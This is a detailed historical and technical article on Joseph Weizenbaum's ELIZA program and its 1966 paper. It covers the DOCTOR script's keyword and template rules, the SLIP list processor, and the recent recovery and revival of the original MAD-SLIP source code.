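# Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA program and the 1966 Communications of the ACM paper

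## What was ELIZA, and what was it built for?

ELIZA was a computer program that held typed conversations in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s and described it in a paper in the January 1966 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. Historians usually count it as the first chatbot, though the word "chatbot" only appeared in the 1990s. Most people know ELIZA as an imitation psychotherapist because of a conversation that Weizenbaum printed in the paper as a typical example.

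The user begins by typing "Men are all alike." The computer types back IN WHAT WAY. The user complains that men are always "bugging us about something or other", and the computer asks for a specific example. The user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the computer replies YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The conversation then turns to the user's unhappiness, mother and father. Twelve exchanges after the boyfriend came up, the user types "Bullies." The computer asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come there.

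The user sat at an electric typewriter, without a screen, connected to a computer elsewhere. They typed one or more sentences with normal punctuation, except for question marks, which the system treated as an instruction to delete the line. Two carriage returns in a row gave control to ELIZA, and the typewriter printed its reply. In the published conversation, ELIZA's lines are in capitals.

That conversation isn't a verbatim record of one session. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, compared it with printouts in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT and found that he had tidied it by hand. In a version dated 22 March 1965, the user hopes to get along with "father", and no mother appears. They think he probably drew on several conversations, but they could not establish who the user was or whether there was more than one. ELIZA's replies look genuine. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025),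 in *ELIZA Reanimated*, typed the user's published lines into a recovered copy of the program, and the output matched the printed dialogue in all but two places.

### The computer and the program

Weizenbaum worked in practical computing before creating ELIZA. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, he fled Nazi Germany with his family as a teenager and served as a meteorologist in the US Army. In the 1950s he worked for General Electric on ERMA, a system that automated check processing for banks. He joined MIT as a visiting professor in 1963.

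There he worked within Project MAC, a research program funded by the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. One of the project's main aims was to show what time-sharing could do. It took over and improved the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which a team under Fernando Corbató had built at MIT's Computation Center, and opened it to many research projects.

CTSS ran on an IBM 7094, an early transistorized computer. Lane and colleagues put its price at $2.9 million, or about $23 million in 2023 money. A user's program had 32k 36-bit words of memory, enough for roughly 200,000 characters at six characters a word. The program and its data had to share that space.

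Most programmers of the period handed in their work as a batch of punched cards and came back hours or days later for the printout, which was too slow for conversation. Giving one person the whole machine would have removed the delay, but it would have been absurdly expensive because the computer would sit idle while that person thought and typed. Time-sharing instead gives each user's program a short turn at the processor and switches between programs quickly. CTSS could serve about 30 people at once, each of whom seemed to have the computer to themselves. Weizenbaum called that impression an "illusion", the same word he used for ELIZA's effect on the people who talked to it. Time-sharing also let him change the program and try it again at the same typewriter. Lane and colleagues think he could not have developed ELIZA without it.

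The program contained nothing about therapy. It read a script, a data file that listed keywords and the rules for turning a sentence containing them into a reply. With a different script, the same program could converse in a different style or language, and by the 1966 paper there were scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, quotes Weizenbaum comparing ELIZA in 1967 to an interpreter that runs the script as a program, and to an actor who depends on a script for lines.

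The script behind the "Men are all alike" conversation is DOCTOR, which makes ELIZA answer roughly like a Rogerian therapist. In Rogerian therapy, named after the American psychologist Carl Rogers, the client takes the lead. The therapist gives little advice or diagnosis, and mostly restates what the client has said and encourages the client to go on. Weizenbaum chose this role because someone can play it while seeming to know almost nothing about the world. People who say "ELIZA" today nearly always mean ELIZA running DOCTOR, and much of the argument about what the program was for comes from confusing the program with the script.

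Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the working-class Londoner whom a speech teacher trains to pass as a lady in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* (1913). He chose the name because a "teacher" could likewise improve the program's language bit by bit, by adding to its script, and not because of any connection with therapy. He wrote that ELIZA, like Shaw's heroine, could be made to *appear* more civilized, but he left the question of how appearance relates to reality to the playwright.

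### Where the idea came from

Weizenbaum was writing about how computers impress people before he joined MIT. In February 1962, while he was at General Electric, the trade magazine *Datamation* published his short article about a program that played gomoku, a game in which each player tries to get five stones in a row on a Go board. Weizenbaum had worked out the strategy, and R. C. Shepardson had written the program. The strategy was simple, and Weizenbaum made no secret of it. He was interested in the program's ability to keep up "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

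Weizenbaum (1962), in *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, starts from a remark he credits to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Behavior looks intelligent to an observer who can't see how it comes about. When the observer does work it out, he feels a little fooled and calls the same behavior "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool people, and he offered a way to score the attempt:

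success = (share of observers fooled) × (time they take to catch on)

Weizenbaum measured a program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by how long it fooled them, so a program that fools 80% of its observers for ten minutes does as well as one that fools 40% for twenty. He joked that the highest IQs belong to programs so complicated that their own programmers have lost track of them.

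He was mocking the field, but the formula has a serious side, since it measures observers and refers to nothing inside the program. The 1966 paper opens on the same theme, with an onlooker who hears how a program works, thinks "I could have written that", and stops regarding it as intelligent. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, directly links the two papers. On this reading, Weizenbaum set out to build the simplest machine he could, stocked with psychological prompts, to test whether people would credit it with intelligence. The papers do share this interest, but the 1962 article ends with suggestions for playing better gomoku, and a shared interest is fairly weak evidence about why he wrote ELIZA.

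Other people also contributed to the idea. The usual account comes from Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979), which draws on interviews with Weizenbaum. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes it at length. In California, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum introduced Weizenbaum to Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who was building computer models of neurosis to understand it better. Weizenbaum already had this kind of work in mind when he made SLIP, the list-handling system in which he later wrote ELIZA. He described SLIP as partly an attempt at a "symbol manipulator for the use of behavioral scientists", and thanked Colby and Feigenbaum for their advice.

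At MIT, McCorduck continues, Weizenbaum wrote a short program that used tricks to answer simple questions. It made him wonder whether simple rules could produce responses that seemed complex. He often drove to work with a neighbor, Victor Yngve, who had developed COMIT, a programming language for matching patterns in strings of symbols. Weizenbaum wondered whether a program could match patterns in English sentences too. The 1966 paper supports this part of the story, which otherwise rests on memory, by citing COMIT and comparing one of ELIZA's pattern symbols to a COMIT symbol with the same function.

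### A caricature of a therapist, or a research platform?

According to McCorduck, Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to simulate, or in his own word "caricature", the conversation between a Rogerian analyst and a patient. The account is valuable because it comes from the man who wrote the program, but he gave it years later. Berry and Ciston date one of the interviews to 1972. In it, Weizenbaum described psychiatrists who had "bombarded" him with praise and urged him to develop the program for clinical use. He came to hate that idea, which gave him a reason to remember ELIZA as a caricature.

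His later recollections don't fit the account very well either. In a 1984 interview reported by Smithsonian magazine, he said he had looked for a conversation in which one party needn't know anything, and had thought of a psychiatrist. With ten more minutes' thought, he said, "I would have come up with a bartender." If a bartender would have done, imitating a therapist can't have been the purpose of ELIZA. McCorduck's description fits the DOCTOR script rather than ELIZA itself. In her defense, the only "serious" scripts so far were the therapist ones, according to the 1966 paper, so ELIZA didn't yet do much else in practice.

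Jeff Shrager, who found ELIZA's lost source code in MIT's archives in 2021, thinks Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for studying how people interpret computers, because he worried they would misinterpret them, and used DOCTOR as the demonstration. Shrager disputes the usual story that Weizenbaum set out to make a chatbot.

Part of Shrager's case rests on the paper's full title, which describes ELIZA as "for the study of natural language communication between man and machine". The title rules out therapy as the declared subject. But the "study" could be about the man, as Shrager's argument requires, or about how to get a machine to handle ordinary English. Most of the paper is about the latter. Its abstract lists five "fundamental technical problems", all to do with processing text or editing scripts, and mentions psychological issues only as a topic for the paper's closing discussion.

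Shrager also relies on Weizenbaum's warning that the example might "run away with what it is supposed to illustrate". This is good evidence that Weizenbaum saw the therapist as an example, but it doesn't show what the therapist was an example of. The next sentence of the paper describes ELIZA as "merely a translating processor", meaning software that turns expressions in one language into expressions in another, and the paper then suggests that the same approach might turn algebra word problems into code that a computer could solve. That passage doesn't mention studying users. The support for Shrager comes a page earlier, where Weizenbaum writes that experiments "may be set up" with ELIZA as the vehicle and sketches some. So he was certainly considering experiments by the time he wrote the paper.

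The most interesting evidence is an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a second paper meant to accompany the first. In March 2024 ELIZAGEN, the website on ELIZA's history that Shrager runs, announced that MIT's archivists had helped to find it. The outline opens with "understanding and misunderstanding". Weizenbaum wrote that either party to a conversation can believe they have been understood when the other has grasped only a fragment. He planned experiments on miscommunication and its repair, discussed uses in teaching, and ended with the unexplained instruction "Build a mathematical model."

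The outline makes it very hard to maintain that later admirers read the research program into ELIZA, because Weizenbaum planned the research in detail at about the time he published ELIZA. But the outline's timing makes it weaker evidence of why he wrote ELIZA. As a companion to the 1966 paper, it presumably dates from around 1965, and the archive printouts show ELIZA already holding conversations in March of that year. ELIZAGEN says the outline sets out the "next steps" for ELIZA, which may differ from the reason for writing it, since people often find out what a tool is good for after they have made it. Shrager also concedes that Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA for research on conversation.

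In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that he "had not realized" that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This is another difficulty for Shrager, because the remark would be odd if Weizenbaum had built the program to study exactly that. It fits better with Smithsonian magazine's version, in which he wanted to demonstrate what was technically possible and the human reaction surprised him. But Weizenbaum had written the 1962 article, so he can hardly have been surprised that people were fooled at all. Perhaps he expected the illusion and misjudged its strength, in which case the 1976 remark weakens Shrager's theory only modestly.

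The more recent *Inventing ELIZA* (Ciston, Berry and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Shrager, uses "platform" in another sense. It describes a chatbot inside a "conversational programming environment", where a user could change the script as well as talk to the chatbot. The source code can settle that claim by showing whether the editing commands exist, but it can't show whether Weizenbaum meant to run experiments on the people at the typewriter. The outline is the best evidence so far on that question, and it makes the research plan close to certain. Shrager's stronger claim, that the plan came before the program, is plausible but unproven.

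## How did ELIZA turn a typed sentence into a reply?

ELIZA finds a word that its script has rules for, splits the sentence around that word, and fits some of the pieces into a stock phrase. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". To seem interested, the foreigner asks how long the speaker has been "very unhappy these days". He can repeat those words in the right place without knowing what they mean.

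The published DOCTOR script has 66 ordinary entries, nearly all for a single English word, and 48 of them contain rules for making replies. The other 18 only replace the word with another or put it in a category. Two special entries, NONE and MEMORY, supply replies when ELIZA finds no keyword. *Try ELIZA*, an online reconstruction by ELIZA Archaeology, replays the published conversation with this script and can trace the rules behind a reply.

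### From the typed line to the keystack

ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right, looking up each word in the script. If it reaches a comma or full stop before it has found a keyword, it deletes everything up to that point and continues scanning. If it has already found a keyword, it deletes everything after the comma or full stop and stops scanning. For example, in "Well, my boyfriend made me come here," the word "Well" has no entry in the script, so ELIZA deletes it at the comma and scans the rest of the sentence.

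ELIZA answers only one phrase per turn, the first that contains a keyword. A user who types three sentences and puts the important one last will probably get a reply to something else.

The recovered code also cuts the text at the word "but", as Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) point out, although Weizenbaum's paper mentions only the comma and the full stop. In the published conversation, the user types "You are not very aggressive" and then, after a "but", suspects the computer of not wanting this noticed. ELIZA replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE. Without the cut, ELIZA would have repeated the suspicion at the end of its question.

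During the same scan, ELIZA swaps certain words, mainly so that the user's phrases make sense when it repeats them back. "My boyfriend made me come here" becomes YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. ELIZA makes these swaps regardless of context, often producing bad English. For example, "You are afraid of me" becomes I ARE AFRAID OF YOU. This does no harm as long as the script's rules allow for it, which they do. One rule matches I ARE, and its reply uses I AM instead. But the swaps make the script confusing to read, because the rules listed under MY have to match the word YOUR.

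ELIZA puts each keyword that has rules on the keystack. If the keyword outranks every keyword so far, it goes on top; otherwise it goes to the bottom. A keyword without a rank counts as 0, and in a tie the earlier word stays ahead. In DOCTOR, "computer" and "machine" have the highest rank, 50. "Name" has 15, "like" and "alike" have 10, "my" has 2, and most keywords have no rank.

Weizenbaum used the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" to show why keywords need ranks. Without them, ELIZA would choose the keyword "I" because it comes first, and might answer "You say you know everybody laughed at you." He gave "everybody" a higher rank because people who talk about "everybody" or "always" very often have a particular person or event in mind, so it is worth asking who. He conceded that rules like this rest on "quite specific hypotheses about the world", so the script does contain a little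 knowledge, put there by its writer.

### Taking the sentence apart and building the reply

The boyfriend line has only one keyword with rules, MY. Its entry has this structure:

```
(MY = YOUR 2
    ((0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)    [four replies])
    ((0 YOUR 0)                [four replies]))
```

The top line gives the swap and the rank. Each line below it starts with a decomposition rule, a template that the sentence either fits or doesn't. In a template:

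- 0 stands for any number of words, including none.
- Any other number *n* stands for exactly *n* words.
- An ordinary word stands for itself.
- A slash marks a category, so (/FAMILY) stands for any word that the script tags as family.
- An asterisk marks a choice, so (*WANT NEED) stands for either of those two words.

Weizenbaum showed the difference between 0 and 1 in a template with the sentence "It seems you hate and love me", ignoring the word swaps. The template (0 YOU 0 ME) matches that sentence, but (0 YOU 1 ME) doesn't, because there are three words between "you" and "me" rather than one.

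ELIZA tries the templates in order. The (/FAMILY) template fails on the boyfriend line because the script has no entry for "boyfriend" or "husband". The script does tag "mother", "father", "sister", "brother", "wife" and "children" as family, and it changes "mom" and "dad" to MOTHER and FATHER. ELIZA then tries (0 YOUR 0), which fits any text containing YOUR. This template comes last because ELIZA would never reach one listed after it. When a template fits, ELIZA numbers the parts of the text. Here part 1 is empty, part 2 is YOUR, and part 3 is BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

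A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule consists of stock words and part numbers, and ELIZA replaces each number with the part it refers to. The first reassembly rule for this template is (YOUR 3), so the reply is YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

ELIZA also stores a number with each template to record which reply it used last. The next sentence that fits the template gets the next reply, and after the last one ELIZA returns to the first. The published conversation uses all four replies for the family template. A remark about getting along with "my mother" gets the first, TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. "My mother takes care of me" gets the second, WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5, where part 5 is TAKES CARE OF YOU. "My father" gets the third, YOUR 4, which becomes YOUR FATHER. Some turns later, another remark about the father gets the fourth, WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF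 YOUR 4.

ELIZA asked who else takes care of the user because that question was next on the list, though it sounds like one a good listener would ask. If the user had typed only "My father" at that point, part 5 would have been empty and ELIZA would have printed WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY.

### Rules that pass the sentence on

Many entries borrow rules from another keyword. The entries for "how" and "when" contain only (=WHAT), an instruction to use the rules for "what". In the transcriptions by the programmer Anthony Hay (2024), WHAT has a single template, (0), which matches any text, and nine replies, beginning with WHY DO YOU ASK. A link like (=WHAT) can also take the place of a reply. A user who types "Am I sick" gets DO YOU BELIEVE YOU ARE SICK the first time. After ELIZA has used all four such replies in the entry for "am", it reaches the fifth item on the list, (=WHAT), and uses the rules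 for "what". Hay counts ten DOCTOR entries with links of this kind.

The sentence "You are like my father in some ways" contains four keywords with rules: YOU, ARE, LIKE and MY. ELIZA puts YOU on the keystack first, then puts ARE underneath because its rank is no higher. LIKE has rank 10 and goes on top. MY has rank 2, so it goes to the bottom, and ELIZA never uses the family rules even though the sentence mentions a father. After the word swaps, the text is I ARE LIKE YOUR FATHER IN SOME WAYS.

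The main template for LIKE is (0 (*AM IS ARE WAS) 0 LIKE 0). It requires a form of "to be" somewhere before "like", which is a rough way to tell a comparison from a statement of fondness. This sentence fits, and the template's only reply is the link (=DIT). DIT is a label for a shared list of questions about resemblance, not a word anyone would type. The list starts with IN WHAT WAY and WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE. ELIZA had already used the first question on the opening line, "Men are all alike", because "alike" also links to DIT, so it uses the second to answer the sentence about the father.

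"I like my father" would fail the test for a comparison. ELIZA would then reach LIKE's last template, (0), whose instruction, NEWKEY, makes the program drop this keyword and start again with the next one on the keystack. The next keyword is I, with a rank of 0, rather than MY, with a rank of 2, because MY went to the bottom when it didn't outrank LIKE. ELIZA would reply YOU SAY YOU LIKE YOUR FATHER instead of asking about the family. Weizenbaum knew that the keystack wasn't fully sorted below the top, but he thought the order "useful and interesting".

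PRE, the most elaborate of the special rules, rewrites the sentence before passing it on. "He says I'm depressed much of the time" has the keyword I'M, which the scan changes to YOU'RE. The template (0 YOU'RE 0) splits the text into HE SAYS, YOU'RE, and DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME. The script has (PRE (YOU ARE 3) (=I)) where a reply would normally be, so ELIZA rebuilds the text as YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME and applies the rules for the keyword I. The script writer therefore doesn't have to repeat every rule about "I am" for "I'm".

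Under the keyword I, the text matches the pattern (0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0). DEPRESSED is part 5, and the first reply is I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5. The rest of the sentence is part 6, which none of the replies use. "He says" was lost in the rewriting, so ELIZA responds with sympathy to what was only the boyfriend's opinion.

On the next turn the user types "It's true. I am unhappy." ELIZA deletes "It's true" at the full stop, and the swaps produce YOU ARE UNHAPPY. The keywords I and AM are both on the keystack with rank 0, and I is on top because it came first. The text fits the same template as before, whose first reply has been used, so ELIZA gives the second, DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE 5. The words "coming here" are fixed text in the script, though they seem to refer to what the user typed about the boyfriend two turns earlier. Any user who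 typed two unhappy sentences would have got the same reply.

Because one PRE rule can lead to another, ELIZA may rewrite a sentence many times before printing anything. Hay, posting as anthay, in *Joseph Weizenbaum’s 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*, links to scripts that make the 1966 program work as a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. In principle, then, a script could carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. DOCTOR comes nowhere near needing this. It uses PRE in just two entries, I'M and YOU'RE. (PRE, NEWKEY and links in place of replies are all missing from the recovered code, an earlier version, so for these the paper is the authority.)

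When the keystack is empty, because the line had no keywords or NEWKEY has used them up, ELIZA can reply with a remark from the script's NONE entry. DOCTOR's NONE entry has four remarks that suit almost anything, including PLEASE GO ON and I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. The recovered program also has a few built-in phrases, such as HMMM and I SEE, in case a keyword's templates all fail.

### How ELIZA came back to the boyfriend

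The script has no entry for "Bullies", but ELIZA's reply to it refers to the boyfriend mentioned twelve turns earlier. The reply comes from MEMORY, which Weizenbaum introduced to make the system respond "more spectacularly" when it finds no keyword.

A script names one keyword for MEMORY to use. In DOCTOR it is MY, presumably because people tend to say "my" about things that matter to them. Whenever MY is the top keyword, ELIZA makes an extra sentence from the user's words before it prepares the ordinary reply, and stores it for later. There are four templates for these stored sentences, and each of them takes the text after YOUR as part 3:

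- LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR 3
- EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3
- BUT YOUR 3
- DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3

ELIZA stores the finished sentence and discards the line the user typed. It keeps the stored sentences in a queue, with the oldest at the front, and deletes each one after printing it.

Weizenbaum wrote that the program picked one of the four templates at random, and that it brought back a stored sentence when "a certain counting mechanism" was in a particular state. He didn't explain the mechanism, which annoyed Anthony Hay, who wanted to build an exact copy of the program and couldn't do it from that description. Hay's *A Certain Counting Mechanism* uses the recovered code to explain how the program picked a template and how the counting mechanism worked.

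ELIZA chooses a template by applying a hash function to the last word of the trimmed text. A hash function turns a word into a number within a fixed range, and always gives the same number for the same word. Here the number runs from 0 to 3, and ELIZA adds 1 to get the template number. The boyfriend line ends in "here", which leads to template 4. The choice is therefore not random, and someone who types the same conversation twice will get the same replies. Weizenbaum may have meant just this by "randomly". Elsewhere in the paper, he describes the lookup of keywords as "randomized (hashed)", as if the two words were interchangeable.

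The counting mechanism runs from 1 to 4 and then starts again. In Weizenbaum's code it begins at 1 and goes up by one with each line the user enters, so it is at 2 for the first line and reaches 4 on the third line and every fourth line after that. If a line has no keyword, ELIZA brings back a stored sentence when the counter is at 4 and the queue isn't empty, and otherwise uses NONE.

"Bullies" is the user's fifteenth line in the published conversation, and the first without a keyword. By then, MY had been the top keyword five times, so ELIZA had five sentences saved in its queue, four about the user's parents and one about her boyfriend. ELIZA printed the oldest, which was the one about the boyfriend. The reply reads as though the program had noticed a connection between bullies and the boyfriend making her see a therapist.

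None of the conditions has anything to do with bullies. If the user had typed one more or one fewer line before that word, the counter would have had a different value, and ELIZA would have replied I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. If the boyfriend line had ended in a different word, the reply might have begun with BUT YOUR BOYFRIEND.

### When the pieces don't fit

The procedure can also produce nonsense. Lane and colleagues typed "your foot itches" into the restored program and got WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES.

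ELIZA follows its rules correctly here. It changes "your" to MY, the template (0 MY 0) puts FOOT ITCHES into part 3, and the first reply on the list, WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY 3, becomes WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES. The reply makes sense only if part 3 names a thing, such as FOOT. But the closing 0 matches every word to the end of the phrase, including the verb, because ELIZA cannot recognize verbs.

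Other replies on the same list have the same weakness. When Lane and colleagues repeated "your spoon is too big", ELIZA replied WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG and then ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG. The next reply was REALLY, MY SPOON IS TOO BIG, which is grammatical because that reply has room for a whole statement. Whether a reply makes sense can therefore depend on how many times the template has come up before. In the same session, "my foot itches" got a suitable reply, WHY DO YOU SAY YOUR FOOT ITCHES.

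Swapping pronouns without regard to grammar causes a different kind of error. English uses "you" as both subject and object, but ELIZA always turns it into I. After adding a rule for greetings, Lane and colleagues typed "hi there you fun program you" and got HELLO FROM THERE I FUN PROGRAM I. DOCTOR sometimes avoids the problem by leaving the wrong word out of the reply. "I hate you" becomes YOU HATE I, which fits the template (0 YOU 0 I 0). The first reply for that template is PERHAPS IN YOUR FANTASY WE 3 EACH OTHER, where 3 stands for the third part of the match, HATE. The reply is grammatical because it omits the incorrect I.

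A script writer could fix the reply to the sentence about the spoon in a similar way, by putting a template such as (0 MY 0 IS 0) ahead of (0 MY 0) and giving it its own replies. The new template wouldn't match the sentence about the foot, which uses "itches" instead of "is", and each additional verb would need another template.

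## What was SLIP, and what does the recovered source code show?

SLIP, short for Symmetric List Processor, is a set of functions for building lists in a computer's memory and taking them apart. ELIZA needed them because nearly everything it handled varied in length. Users typed as many words as they liked, and a script could have any number of keywords, each with any number of templates and replies.

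A computer's memory is a long row of numbered locations. If a program stores the words of a sentence in neighboring locations, inserting one word means moving everything after it. A list processor instead puts each item in a cell with the address of the next cell, which can be anywhere in memory. To insert an item, the program takes a spare cell and changes the addresses on either side.

Lists can also contain lists. In *Knotted List Structures*, Weizenbaum (1962) described a forerunner of SLIP in which every list had a name. Putting that name in a cell of another list made the first list a sublist of the second, and sublists could have sublists of their own. ELIZA's scripts have this structure, and each pair of parentheses encloses a list. In the entry for MY, for example, a template and its replies form one sublist, and the template and each reply are lists inside it.

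A SLIP cell holds the addresses of both the previous cell and the next, hence the "symmetric" in SLIP's full name. A header cell joins the two ends of the list, so a program can reach the last item as directly as the first. This used extra memory because each cell took up two of the computer's 36-bit words, one for the addresses and one for the item.

ELIZA uses SLIP lists in both directions. It trims sentences with one SLIP function that removes everything to the left of a comma and another that removes everything to the right. Its MEMORY queue is a list, with new items added at the bottom and old ones removed from the top.

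A program moves through a list by creating a reader, which keeps track of one position. Each step left or right fetches an item and sets a flag, which is negative for an ordinary item, zero for a sublist, and positive when the reader is back at the header. One printing routine in Weizenbaum's recovered code uses the flag to handle nested lists. When it reaches a sublist, it sets the current reader aside, starts a new one inside the sublist, and returns to the old one when the sublist ends.

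### Functions instead of a new language

List processing began with IPL, a series of languages that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used to write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s. IPL was slow and ugly, with built-in functions that had names like J123. John McCarthy's alternative was Lisp, a complete new language organized around lists. Weizenbaum instead wrote functions that programmers could call from FORTRAN, a language many of them already used for scientific work.

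He gave his reason in the September 1963 paper that introduced SLIP. Most programming jobs need several techniques, he argued, so it makes sense to keep a variety of tools together. A FORTRAN programmer who took up SLIP would be "adding to a vocabulary of an already assimilated language" rather than learning a new one. Shrager reads the passage as a criticism of Lisp, though Weizenbaum didn't name it. Weizenbaum made much the same argument explicitly about Lisp in a review of LISP 2, a planned successor. He accepted that Lisp could in principle compute anything computable, but thought many important problems needed more than symbol manipulation.

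Speed was another advantage of his approach. The makers of a similar FORTRAN package estimated that its programs would run about five times as fast as the same programs in an interpreted language like IPL.

SLIP didn't stay tied to FORTRAN. The FORTRAN compiler was too big for interactive use on CTSS, whose main high-level language was MAD (Michigan Algorithm Decoder), so Weizenbaum rebuilt SLIP for MAD. ELIZA's language, MAD-SLIP, is MAD with calls to SLIP functions. These three lines from ELIZA bring back a MEMORY sentence:

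```
OUT=POPTOP.(MYLIST)
TXTPRT.(OUT,0)
IRALST.(OUT)
```

POPTOP takes the oldest sentence off the list, TXTPRT prints it, and IRALST returns its cells to the pool of free memory. The functions that match templates and assemble replies also belong to MAD-SLIP, although the 1963 paper doesn't describe them. Partly because MAD-SLIP supplies these functions, ELIZA's main program is only about 230 lines long, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*.

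### Looking up a word

ELIZA uses a hash function to look up keywords, as it does to choose MEMORY templates, but with a larger range. This lets it quickly reject words that aren't keywords, which make up most of a typical sentence. Searching the keywords one by one would take longest for these words, because each would have to be compared with every keyword.

The 1966 program had a table of 128 slots. As it loaded a script, it hashed each keyword to a slot number and put the keyword's whole entry on a list in that slot. "Always", for example, went to slot 14. When the user typed a word, ELIZA hashed it the same way and looked only in the matching slot. If the slot was empty, the word couldn't be a keyword.

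Weizenbaum reported that the largest dictionary so far had about 50 keywords and that no slot held more than two of them. He presumably left out words that ELIZA only swaps or tags, since DOCTOR has 66 entries with those included. Even 66 entries leave at least 62 slots empty. If the hash function spreads words evenly, ELIZA can rule out roughly half of all non-keywords without any comparisons, and most of the others after one or two.

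ELIZA stored each keyword and its rules on the same list, so finding the keyword also located the rules. The keystack held readers rather than words, each already positioned one step from the keyword's first template.

The recovered code has only 32 keyword slots, plus one for NONE. The program first looks for a keyword with the same first six letters as the input word, because six letters fit in one machine word, and then compares the rest. Two keywords that begin with the same six letters, such as "computer" and "computers", always share a slot. The program tests only the first, so it never finds the second.

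### Why people thought ELIZA was a Lisp program

The 1966 paper included the full DOCTOR script but none of the program's code. The script uses nested parentheses, as Lisp does, so anyone skimming the paper could easily have mistaken the script for a Lisp program.

Soon after the paper came out, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote his own ELIZA from the published description to learn Lisp. BBN later built the core of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's program spread across the network with BBN's Lisp. The computer that ran Weizenbaum's ELIZA was never on the network. Lane and colleagues point out that even MIT's AI students mostly encountered Cosell's version, on machines a few floors away from the original.

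Lisp was becoming the standard language of AI research, which made it easier to assume, wrongly, that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in it. At the System Development Corporation, another research contractor, Jeff Barnett wrote a small Lisp system in a weekend just to run ELIZA, which kept visitors out of the researchers' way. A 2011 history article, *Eliza, Part 1*, stated that Weizenbaum used Lisp, and its author added a correction after a reader commented. Even Lane and colleagues, who know the code very well, expand SLIP as "Symmetric Lisp Processor".

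Hobbyists got to know ELIZA through a BASIC version written in 1973 by Shrager, who later found the original program. *Creative Computing* magazine published his version in 1977, the year the Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80 appeared. The program was only a couple of pages long, so owners of the new machines could type it in and adapt it. It led to hundreds of other versions and helped displace the original.

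ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA* compares 27 versions on 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether the program ranks keywords. Cosell's Lisp version has the same overall design as the original, though Cosell never saw Weizenbaum's code. The BASIC versions typically leave out memory and keyword ranks. So the Lisp version misled people about the language ELIZA was written in, while the BASIC versions introduced the public to a cruder program. The comparison is too coarse to separate the original from Hay's C++ reconstruction, which follows the 1966 paper and has features that the recovered code lacks.

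### Getting the printout to run

Shrager searched Weizenbaum's papers at MIT with the help of an archivist, Myles Crowley. The first folder they opened, in a box labeled "computer conversations", contained a printout of ELIZA, with an early DOCTOR script on the same continuous paper. Lane and colleagues date the find to 2021, but Hay gives 2020. Shrager announced it on 23 May 2021, after Weizenbaum's estate had agreed to put the code in the public domain.

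Nobody knew whether this version worked. The code, including the SLIP functions, was about 2,600 lines long, mostly without comments. Scanning software couldn't read the faded print reliably, so Hay and Arthur Schwarz typed most of it in by hand. Rupert Lane then compiled it on an emulated IBM 7094 running CTSS.

Several functions were missing, including LETTER, which wasn't in any manual the team could find. They worked out from the surrounding code that it sorted characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. They also had to write INLST, which Berry and Ciston (2025) call "crucial" because template matching and reply building both depend on it.

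On an early run, ELIZA printed a garbled greeting and crashed when given the input "Men are all alike." The team traced the crash to one wrong character in the low-level code. On 21 December 2024, Lane announced that ELIZA was running again, and it now answered the same line with "IN WHAT WAY". In the running version, 96% of the code is unchanged from what Shrager found.

The team tested the recovered code on the published conversation, using the published script because they had no recorded conversation for the early scripts in the printout. Two inputs went wrong. "He says I'm depressed much of the time" needs PRE, which the recovered code doesn't have, so ELIZA printed the word PRE followed by junk characters. "You are like my father in some ways" leads to a link in place of a reply. This version can't follow such a link, so ELIZA printed = DIT.

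The rest of the conversation matched, which is good evidence that the team rebuilt the missing functions correctly. But the two failures suggest that the published conversation came from a later version of ELIZA.

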